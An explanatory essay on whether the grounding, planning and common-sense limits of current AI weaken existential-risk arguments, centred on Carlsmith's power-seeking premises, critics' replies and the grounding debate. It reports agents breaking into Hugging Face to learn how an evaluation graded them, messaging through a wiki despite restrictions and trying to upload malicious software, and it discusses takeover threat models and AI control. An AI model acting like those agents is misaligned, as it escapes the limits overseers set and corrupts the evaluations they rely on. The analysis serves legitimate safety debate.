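# Do the limits of current AI systems in grounding, planning and common sense weaken the case for existential risk?

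## What must an AI system be able to do for the existential-risk arguments to work?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. Prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have voiced concern about it. Critics often reply that current AI systems still make mistakes that few adults would make, and infer that the technology is too limited to support forecasts of catastrophe.

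The critics point to limits in four areas. Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things in the world they represent. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that adults apply without being told to. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Steady agency, or coherence, is how consistently a system's behaviour serves the same objective across repeated attempts, different wordings of a task, and time. How much a limit in any of these areas weakens the case for existential risk depends on what the risk arguments require.

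Authors define existential risk differently. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, follows Toby Ord in defining it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes a world in which AI systems hold political control and people keep a good deal of personal freedom. A stricter definition gives a lower probability, so two estimates of "existential risk" may not measure the same thing.

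### From language model to agent

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. The training software cuts text into short pieces called tokens, feeds the network a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text, which takes a good deal of information about grammar, facts and the usual course of events. The network learns this information from the text, and nobody can simply read off from the weights what it has learned. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's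 ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions.

Reinforcement learning trains a model using a score instead of a text to imitate. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a coding task with tests. The model writes many attempts, and the training software makes the kinds of text that ended in a correct answer more likely. After enough of this training, the model writes long intermediate reasoning before it answers, in which it tries an approach, finds an error and goes back. Developers call the result a reasoning model. Because reinforcement learning rewards success at a task rather than resemblance to human writing, it comes closer than text prediction to the goal-directed behaviour that the risk arguments are about.

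An agent is an AI system that pursues an objective by taking a series of actions with tools and observing the results. To make one from a language model, developers place the model inside an ordinary program that runs in a loop. If the task is to fix a software bug, the model might first output a command to open a file. The program runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input, the model outputs its next command, and the loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The loop lets the model act over many steps, but a good part of the risk argument depends on the model choosing those steps because of the results it expects from them, which the loop does not guarantee.

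### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's report remains a convenient statement of the argument because he divided the argument into premises and assigned a probability to each. He wrote about systems with three properties.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. Carlsmith does not require human-level ability across the board, let alone superintelligence.
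- **Agentic planning.** The system has objectives, uses some model of how the world works to choose a plan that serves them, and then carries the plan out. Merely writing out a plan on request does not qualify. On the other hand, the objectives need not be simple or long-term, and the system need not plan all the time. By this standard MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, counts as an agentic planner; a thermostat does not.
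- **Strategic awareness.** The models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could answer about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. The Go program AlphaGo fails here, since its model of the world ends at the edge of the board.

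Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He gave each of his six premises a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of these numbers.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
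| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
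| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The sixth premise is needed because Ord's definition concerns the value of the future, and a future under AI control might conceivably be good. Anyone who counts a permanent loss of control as existential in itself needs no further argument for that premise.

Carlsmith was unsure of his figures, and his total ranged from about 1% to about 40% depending on whether he used low-end or high-end guesses for the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's future, though he did not tie that figure to the six premises or to 2070.

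A reader who accepts Carlsmith's other estimates can still reach a small total by disputing only the first premise. Someone convinced that the limits make APS systems very unlikely to be feasible before 2070 might lower that premise's probability from 65% to 10%, which would reduce the total to 0.8%. Carlsmith thought anything under 10% for that premise "weirdly confident".

### Why a system would seek power

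The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with so many different final goals that agents with quite different goals will tend to pursue them. This requires no malice or survival instinct. Carlsmith's example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team received any for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to get over the barricade with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Controlling the objects helped with both goals, so the teams came to compete for control.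 Carlsmith concedes that the setting was very simple, and it is unclear how much planning the players did.

The fact that power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual case for the second claim supports only the first. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The risk argument needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Carlsmith conceded in a February 2025 essay that he had earlier left the idea too amorphous. He now says that whether an AI system "goes rogue" depends on its chance of success, what it would have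 to do along the way, and how good its best alternative is by its own standards.

### Two books that assume more

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) both require a more capable system than Carlsmith does, one that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom leaves open how such a system might come about, and much of his case depends on speed. He argues that a project that pulls ahead fast enough gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith observes that the argument depends heavily on this assumption, because a system that could take over easily, by many different routes, would need only a weak reason to do it. If takeover isn't that easy, the system's particular motives and options start to matter. Yudkowsky and Soares base more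 of their case on how developers now make AI. They argue that training grows a system whose workings nobody designed, so a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals nobody chose and would kill everyone. They decline to say when anyone might build one.

Other arguments require less than any of these. Cappelen and colleagues think millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons could be enough.

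### Which premise each limit would touch

Poor grounding would count against the first premise because that premise requires strategic awareness. A system whose internal states had no proper connection to computers, money and people could hardly represent what power over them would bring. But Carlsmith counts a system as strategically aware if it comes close enough that the difference doesn't affect predictions of its behaviour. The premise would therefore not be weakened if a language model's words lacked meaning in some philosophical sense, but the model still worked out correctly what would happen if somebody cut its power and used the answer in its plans. Poor grounding would weaken the premise only if it led to wrong forecasts, or to forecasts the system could not use.

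Planning is part of the definition of an APS system, so a lasting inability to plan would directly weaken the first premise. It could also weaken the second, because developers have less reason to build planners if other kinds of system do the valuable work. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the second premise comes mainly from that possibility. He remarks that claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so AI will need Y too" have a poor track record. That is a reason to doubt both the assumption that useful AI must plan and the assumption that a system without human-like planning cannot do a strategist's work. A system can also plan even if none of its components does so alone. In Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, one component proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical.

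Carlsmith's list of properties does not include common sense, and a lack of it would affect his premises differently. The first premise could survive, because a system might surpass every human at hacking and still misjudge what happens in a kitchen. The fifth looks more vulnerable. To disempower humanity against resistance, a system would have to hide its activities, obtain money and computing power, and get people to work for it, often in situations no one had prepared it for. A system that kept misreading ordinary situations would give itself away or fail. A lack of common sense may strengthen the third premise, since it is harder to give a system the objective people intend if it misses what they take for granted.

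If AI systems could not stick to their plans, that would mainly weaken the fourth and fifth premises. One condition in Carlsmith's 2025 essay is "adequate execution coherence", which means that the system must carry out the plan it has chosen and not drop it later for some other priority. Its planning must also drive what it does, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth having. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on agency and motivation. His original report expressly did not require objectives that stay constant across circumstances, so a system that behaved differently from one conversation to the next could still qualify if it kept to one plan for as long as that plan took.

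In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts the same premises for a different reason. She argues that the goal-directedness customers will pay for may be much weaker than the kind that makes most goals deadly. She imagines systems that plan strategy for a supermarket chain and forecast its markets, but never pursue a shocking new route to profit, because they follow a pattern of behaviour rather than maximizing anything. If useful AI stays like that, it will seek little power, however intelligent it becomes.

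### Present models and future systems

These arguments are about future AI systems, not the models now in use. Grace guesses that the training methods of 2022 produced something closer to a bundle of reflexes than to a maximizer, but adds that "present systems aren't the concern". Carlsmith's first premise covers any AI system that people could build by 2070, whether or not it is a language model. A failed planning test therefore bears on that premise only if later systems will share the cause of the failure and nobody will find a way around it in time. Those who expect the limits to disappear also rely on further assumptions, because rising test scores support the premise only if the rise continues and the tests measure the abilities that research, hacking or political strategy demand.

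How much a limit weakens the case also depends on the time frame. Some critics argue that making language models larger cannot produce planning, which will need a new design. Cappelen and colleagues, who look ahead a few thousand years, reply that this may bear more on the next few decades than on the millennia after them. Carlsmith chose 2070 largely as a reminder that many of his readers would live to see the outcome, and he holds that the main arguments do not depend on any particular period. A limit that took sixty years to overcome would greatly lower his estimate for 2070 but leave the rest of the reasoning intact. A limit would defeat the first premise outright only if it withstood every method that people might try.

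## How do critics argue from present limits to a low risk?

Critics usually claim that dangerous systems are a long way off, that the field is improving the wrong kind of system, that nothing observed so far bears out the forecasts, or that organizations will adopt AI so slowly that people stay in charge of it. Hardly any make the stronger claim that some limits can't be overcome by any method. Each of the usual claims supports the conclusion that existential risk is low only with a further premise, which critics often leave unstated.

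### How far off is human-level AI?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, sees little risk because AI is still far from human-level intelligence. He told Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The French site Developpez.com, in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), paraphrases him, possibly from older remarks, as saying that AI will have to reach the level of a rat, and then of a dog, before it reaches the human level. On this view, a language model's fluency is a misleading sign of how close it is to human intelligence. A rat can't write an essay, but it can find its way around an unfamiliar cellar and remember which food made it ill, and a machine that can't match those abilities still has most of the way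 to go to reach the human level.

Critics argue that present systems understand the physical world less well than animals do, and that a system would need at least human-level ability to overpower humanity. Because ability rises level by level, they say, researchers will have to build systems at the lower levels first. They conclude that people will see dangerous AI coming well in advance and have time to make it safe.

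The argument depends mostly on the idea that ability rises level by level. But a system could meet Carlsmith's standard of capability through hacking or persuasion and still be worse than a rat at other tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who also criticize the catastrophe forecasts, admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) that they underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to perform very strongly on some tasks while failing at others that people find easier. As a result, they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. LeCun could answer that hacking alone does not disempower humanity, and that a system that understands the world less well than a dog would fail at much else that a takeover involves. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on which abilities a takeover requires, and ranking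 AI against animals does not establish that.

Showing that advanced AI is far off also doesn't show that it will be safe. LeCun argues separately that competent engineers can keep AI under control, and he calls this year's incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable". That argument concerns how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, so someone could accept everything he says about rats and dogs and still doubt that engineers can do this.

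### Is the field moving in the right direction?

Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, questions whether counting AI's successes can show how far away general AI is. Journalists and companies had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards it. Mitchell sees this as an example of what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called the first-step fallacy. This is the belief that the field has been moving along a continuum towards AI since the first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Climbing higher would bring the monkey a few metres closer to the moon, but better climbing would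 never lead to a rocket. Dreyfus argued that the problem of common sense breaks the supposed continuum, and Mitchell agrees.

The history of the field partly supports her view. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. Funding collapsed in the 1970s, and again at the end of the 1980s after expert systems failed. These programs applied rules written by human specialists, but the specialists had relied on everyday knowledge they never thought to write down, so the programs broke in unfamiliar situations.

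Mitchell argues that neural networks break for a related reason, shortcut learning. A network may learn a statistical association that gives the right answers on its training data for the wrong reasons, then fail where the association no longer holds. High test scores can hide this weakness. By 2021 the best systems had outscored humans on several tests of reading and language understanding, but Mitchell thinks they did not come near the general abilities the tests were named after. She cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers would call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

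If Mitchell is right, high scores are a poor guide for arguing either that general AI is near or that it is far away. She left open whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing". Her examples of what machines found hardest included carrying on a conversation, which language models now do fluently, though their fluency could also depend on shortcuts.

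Her argument implies a low risk only if the danger lies in general, humanlike intelligence, which narrow progress does not lead to. If narrow progress could itself produce dangerous systems, it would matter a great deal, and by Carlsmith's standard at least part of the danger can be reached that way.

The argument from present limits to a low risk also depends on the field staying on its present path, so someone can doubt language models without doubting the risk. In late 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, told Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* about an experiment from 1998. He had trained small neural networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but systematically failed on odd ones, because even numbers in binary always end in 0 and the networks had never seen a 1 in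 that place. Marcus thinks today's much larger networks have the same weakness far from their training data, and he wants researchers to combine them with the explicit rules and symbols of classical AI.

Marcus doubts language models, but he expects someone to find a new idea, which he said "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". On that timetable, a reader who shares all his doubts could still expect much more capable systems well before Carlsmith's date of 2070. Marcus has also taken his criticism of AI companies and policy to the US Senate, so his low opinion of the technology has not made him relaxed about it. LeCun, who is working on another design at his company AMI Labs, also doubts language models, but he expects no catastrophe from what replaces them. Sceptics of language models must therefore disagree about the risk because of other premises.

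### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. All four spent time on how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. But the motion named no date and no type of system, so neither a slow timetable nor a dead end for language models would defeat it. The motion would still hold if the threat came in 2090 from a design nobody has thought of yet.

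The speakers also disagreed about safety work. LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem as they went along. Tegmark and Bengio replied, in effect, that people had to acknowledge the risk in order to solve it. These positions are closer than they sounded on stage, since LeCun was forecasting the outcome with precautions and his opponents were describing the danger without them. They still disagreed about how difficult the precautions are, and the failings of a 2023 chatbot are little help in settling that.

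Mitchell opened and closed with a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does now, such as misinformation and bias. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) because they found that academics had rarely examined such scepticism rigorously. One premise is that warnings of catastrophe feed hype and investment. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused the growth. The success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry more simply. In any case, the complaint is about where attention should go, and a danger can distract people from other problems whether or not it is likely.

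Mitchell also disputes the probability. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", partly because she does not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

### Has anyone observed what the forecasts require?

Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches management at the University of Tunis, makes the charge of speculation central to his paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He traces both to an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good thought that if a machine could design better machines than its makers could, it would set off a runaway process of improvement, which he called an "intelligence explosion".

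El Louadi checks the record up to November 2025 for the steps in this chain and finds no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what people intended. He regards the faults that models do have, such as inventing facts or flattering users, as ordinary statistical defects. He concludes that sixty years without these developments justify a Bayesian update towards scepticism about a near-term catastrophe.

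The size of that update should depend on what the forecasts implied we would see by now. Suppose a reader gives the risk hypothesis a 10% probability, and thinks the chance of seeing no signs of danger by late 2025 was 90% if the hypothesis is true and 100% if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should lower the estimate only to about 9%. If the chance under a true hypothesis was 30% instead, the estimate should fall to about 3%. Good's explosion requires a machine that can do its designers' work, and for most of those sixty years no computer came close, so the lack of signs over that period is weak evidence against the risk. El Louadi's conclusion holds only if signs of danger would appear well before the danger itself.

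El Louadi's two main charts support his argument less than they seem to. The first shows a model's "loss", a measure of its prediction errors, falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden break that would suggest self-improvement. But he calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a scaling law, an equation that relates computing power to loss, so it would be smooth however the models performed. The second chart compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The maximum MMLU score is 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach it, however fast they are improving at other things.

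El Louadi's claim that the record contains no autonomous agency no longer holds after events in 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through an old wiki despite restrictions on communicating, and others that tried to upload malicious software to a repository. After these incidents, El Louadi's statement that standard techniques had cut catastrophic failure rates by orders of magnitude every year looks hard to defend. His claim about lethal misalignment is easier to defend, because Narayanan and Kapoor judge that the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at concealing what they had done. The break-in does not bear directly on self-improvement.

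### Will slow adoption keep people in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor first made their own case for a low risk in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They separate three processes that run at different speeds: researchers develop new methods, companies build applications on them, and organizations adopt the applications and change how they work. Adoption has historically been slow and uncertain. They therefore expect most of AI's economic and social effects to take decades, and a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI systems.

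The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" depends less on the limits of current models than the others do. The essay describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025, although its authors consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They were puzzled when interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter of the same name, they wrote that readers who came round to their view because of one product may have misunderstood that view.

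The critics' argument from present limits is mainly about reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors want developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that handles nine out of ten invoices correctly is fairly accurate, but a company still can't let it handle the accounts unsupervised if nobody knows which invoice it will get wrong. Organizations that are accountable for mistakes will keep a person in charge of such a system, which gives people time to discover its faults before much depends on it.

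All this limits the risk only if harmful uses of AI face the same bottlenecks as profitable ones. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that many bottlenecks stand between rising capability and its effects, good or bad, "especially" for anyone who wants to integrate AI usefully into the economy. That implies the bottlenecks slow other uses less. A hospital has to test an AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it benefits, but an agent that attacks computers over the internet doesn't need its victims to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against scenarios in which AI systems gain power because people have handed them the economy, but a much weaker one against an attack from inside a laboratory. Narayanan himself calls existential threats, along with mass unemployment, "valid things to worry about".

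The Hugging Face break-in happened before any wide deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now consider it plausible that better agents will shift the advantage in cybersecurity towards attackers, and they call for urgent investment in "AI control", meaning safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can access.

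They also claim that the episode gives some support to their framework, which predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would become visible while it was still relatively harmless. The agents were caught early and provoked a fierce public reaction. But one incident is weak evidence that later ones will go the same way, and they say it is an open question whether companies will change their behaviour. Their position has become more conditional as a result. In 2025 they argued that people could remain in control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. In 2026 they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest in it.

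### A permanent stall or a delay?

Cappelen and colleagues help show how much these arguments would have to prove. They start from the simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity. They then sort the ways this argument could fail into four "survival stories".

- **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
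- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to such systems.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Some systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The arguments from distance, from the wrong path and from missing evidence all belong to the technical plateau story, in which progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous. The argument from slow adoption fits the oversight story better. A technical plateau in Cappelen and colleagues' sense is a very strong claim, because it must last a few thousand years and rule out both AI that escapes control and AI that could help terrorists destroy humanity. They mention some reasons to expect a stall, such as a shortage of human writing to train on and signs that models learn poorly from text that other models produce,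 but neither obstacle need last that long. LeCun describes the levels AI will pass through on its way to human level, so he is predicting a delay. Once the delay is over, he needs one of the other stories, which he finds in his confidence in good engineering.

Cappelen and colleagues want the taxonomy to shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to explain how humanity survives. But sceptics can use the taxonomy too, because humanity survives if any one of its four stories holds. If each story had a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance of all four failing would be only about 6%. A moderate critic doesn't need to prove that AI progress will stall permanently, but does have to address the other stories.

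### What a lower feasibility estimate changes

Carlsmith's figures show how much an argument from limits can achieve by itself. Such an argument bears most directly on his first premise, the feasibility of APS systems by 2070. Multiplying his other five estimates gives

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079,

so his total is about 7.9% of whatever probability a reader assigns to feasibility. With his original 65%, the result is 5.1%. A critic who finds the limits serious and lowers feasibility to 20% gets 1.6%.

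The total falls in proportion to the first estimate, here to less than a third of the original. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety research might reasonably take that reduction into account, but it falls far short of justifying LeCun's lack of any worry. To push the total below one in a thousand by lowering the first estimate alone, a critic would have to put the chance of such systems by 2070 below about 1.3%, and none of the arguments above comes close to justifying a figure that low.

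The other five estimates stay the same, because the limits of current models are little evidence of how an advanced system would behave. Readers who are more pessimistic about those five premises will get a much higher total risk from the same doubts about feasibility. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that all five hold, given feasibility, still gets 10% after cutting feasibility to 20%. Holding the five estimates fixed is a simplification, since a lack of common sense, for example, might raise the third.

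Much of the probability that the critic removes from the years before 2070 may move to the years after. If the feasibility estimate is 20% for 2070 but 80% for 2150, and the other estimates stay the same, the total for 2150 is 6.3%, higher than Carlsmith's original figure for 2070. Those other estimates could fall over the extra eighty years if researchers learned to build systems that do not seek power and governments learned to keep unsafe ones out of use.

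## Do language models grasp the world their words describe?

Critics who say that language models don't understand the world often have in mind the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared such a computer to someone who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Because the dictionary defines characters only with other characters, the learner could not use it to connect any of them to things in the world, such as dogs or rainstorms.

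Harnad was writing about the AI of his day, which applied explicit rules to symbols, and he thought that combining symbols with neural networks might solve the problem. The problem recurs in a new form with language models, which calculate with vectors (long lists of numbers). If a model trains only on text, it isn't obvious how any of its vectors could be about dogs rather than just the word "dog".

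### The octopus argument

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it gets by with the kind of praise B used to send. But when a bear attacks A, who asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and can't send back anything useful.

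Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language, its observable marks and sounds, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

The story is persuasive largely because the octopus fails to help A with the bear, but the octopus has overheard only one pair of correspondents. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, including survival guides and physics textbooks, and a current model can give A sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice still means something only to A. That would preserve their claim about meaning, but they could no longer use it to predict that the system will be useless in an emergency. They also limited the claim to systems trained on form alone. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for code that passes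 its tests, the behaviour of a computer helps shape the model, as well as what people have written.

### Five kinds of grounding

People who disagree about whether language models are grounded may mean different things by the word. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five kinds of grounding in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as the word "dog" to dogs.
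- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to perception and movement, such as the sight of a dog or the feel of stroking one.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words, such as "bark" and "animal".
- **Communicative grounding** comes about when speakers adjust to each other until they share an understanding of what they are discussing.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to a store of knowledge, such as an encyclopedia.

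Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's problem is about referential grounding. Relational links connect words to other words, as in the Chinese dictionary, and an encyclopedia is more text that also needs grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them on this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

In a later post of the same title on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected that state because carrying the information helped the system succeed.

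Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on text can meet both conditions for referential grounding: its internal states can carry information about the world, and training can select them for carrying it. Text carries information about the world because people write about the world they live in. This link is indirect, but so is the link people rely on when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. Developers then train chatbots further to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. This training preserves internal states that help the model answer correctly because of the information they carry. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that text prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games. If they are right, a model doesn't need a body or a camera for referential grounding, and adding one wouldn't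 guarantee it.

The argument from further training is weaker where people rate the answers. Training then favours what raters approve of, and they can approve of a convincing error as readily as the truth, so the surviving states might carry information about what people find believable. The argument is stronger where a program checks the answers, as it does for mathematics and code. The two conditions are also modest, since, as Coelho Mollo and Millière stress, a system can meet them without having a mind or understanding language.

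### Is the grounding borrowed?

In December 2025, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argued in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can interpret what others have written and also draw on direct experience of the world. A language model receives the question as tokens and produces more tokens, which a person then interprets. The model's route includes no experience of the world. When a model outputs "Paris is the capital of France", it reproduces a pattern in human writing that exists because people have had experience of Paris. They accept that some of a model's internal states may track features of the world, but hold that this tracking is parasitic on the work of human writers.

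They also offer an exact definition of failure. For a person's situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) the set of claims that a person reads in the model's output. The model succeeds when

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that everything in the output has support in the human sources. Anything outside that set counts as a hallucination, such as the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented for a customer. Floridi and colleagues think hallucinations are built into the design, because a model without independent access to the world cannot tell a plausible pattern from a true one.

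This definition measures faithfulness to human sources rather than accuracy about the world. Floridi and colleagues count a correct answer to a programming question as a failure when it comes from the customer-service chatbot of Klarna, a payments company, because the answer lies outside the sources the chatbot is supposed to use. Their framework therefore cannot show how well a system forecasts events.

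Floridi and colleagues also don't think cameras or robot bodies would change the verdict, since these would give the system digital data and not the world itself. But a human brain receives nerve signals from the eyes and hands, and we don't conclude from this that people are out of touch with the world. Floridi and colleagues say the difference lies in the richness of human experience and in people's responsibility for what they assert. Both may matter a great deal for meaning, but it is unclear why a system would need either one to make accurate forecasts.

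The physicist Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a middle position. He thinks both sides rely too much on the idea that a single hook connects a word to a thing. Nobody can inspect such a hook in another person's head. People judge that someone is referring to Paris because that person can answer questions about it, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Rhee calls the structure behind this ability a "referential profile", made up of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social uses.

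A language model lacks the memories, perceptions and feelings, but Rhee argues that it can inherit part of the profile. People's dealings with the world shape their language, which becomes training data, and training turns the relations in that data into numerical relations inside the network. Any reference a model achieves would be derivative, as Floridi and colleagues say of its semantic competence, but Rhee does not conclude that the model has no reference at all. His proposal also suggests the more testable question of how much of the world's structure is preserved through text and training, and whether the model can use it.

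### Othello and the streets of New York

Researchers have tried to answer that question by looking for world models inside neural networks. A world model is an internal representation of how part of the world works, which a system can use to predict the effects of a change or action. Most of these experiments use small, artificial worlds because researchers then know exactly what a correct model would contain.

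In the board game Othello, placing one disc can flip many others, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict the next move from millions of such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate program that tries to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to recover the contents of each square. The probe got fewer than one square in fifty wrong.

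A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal activity to make a disc register as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. This is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves.

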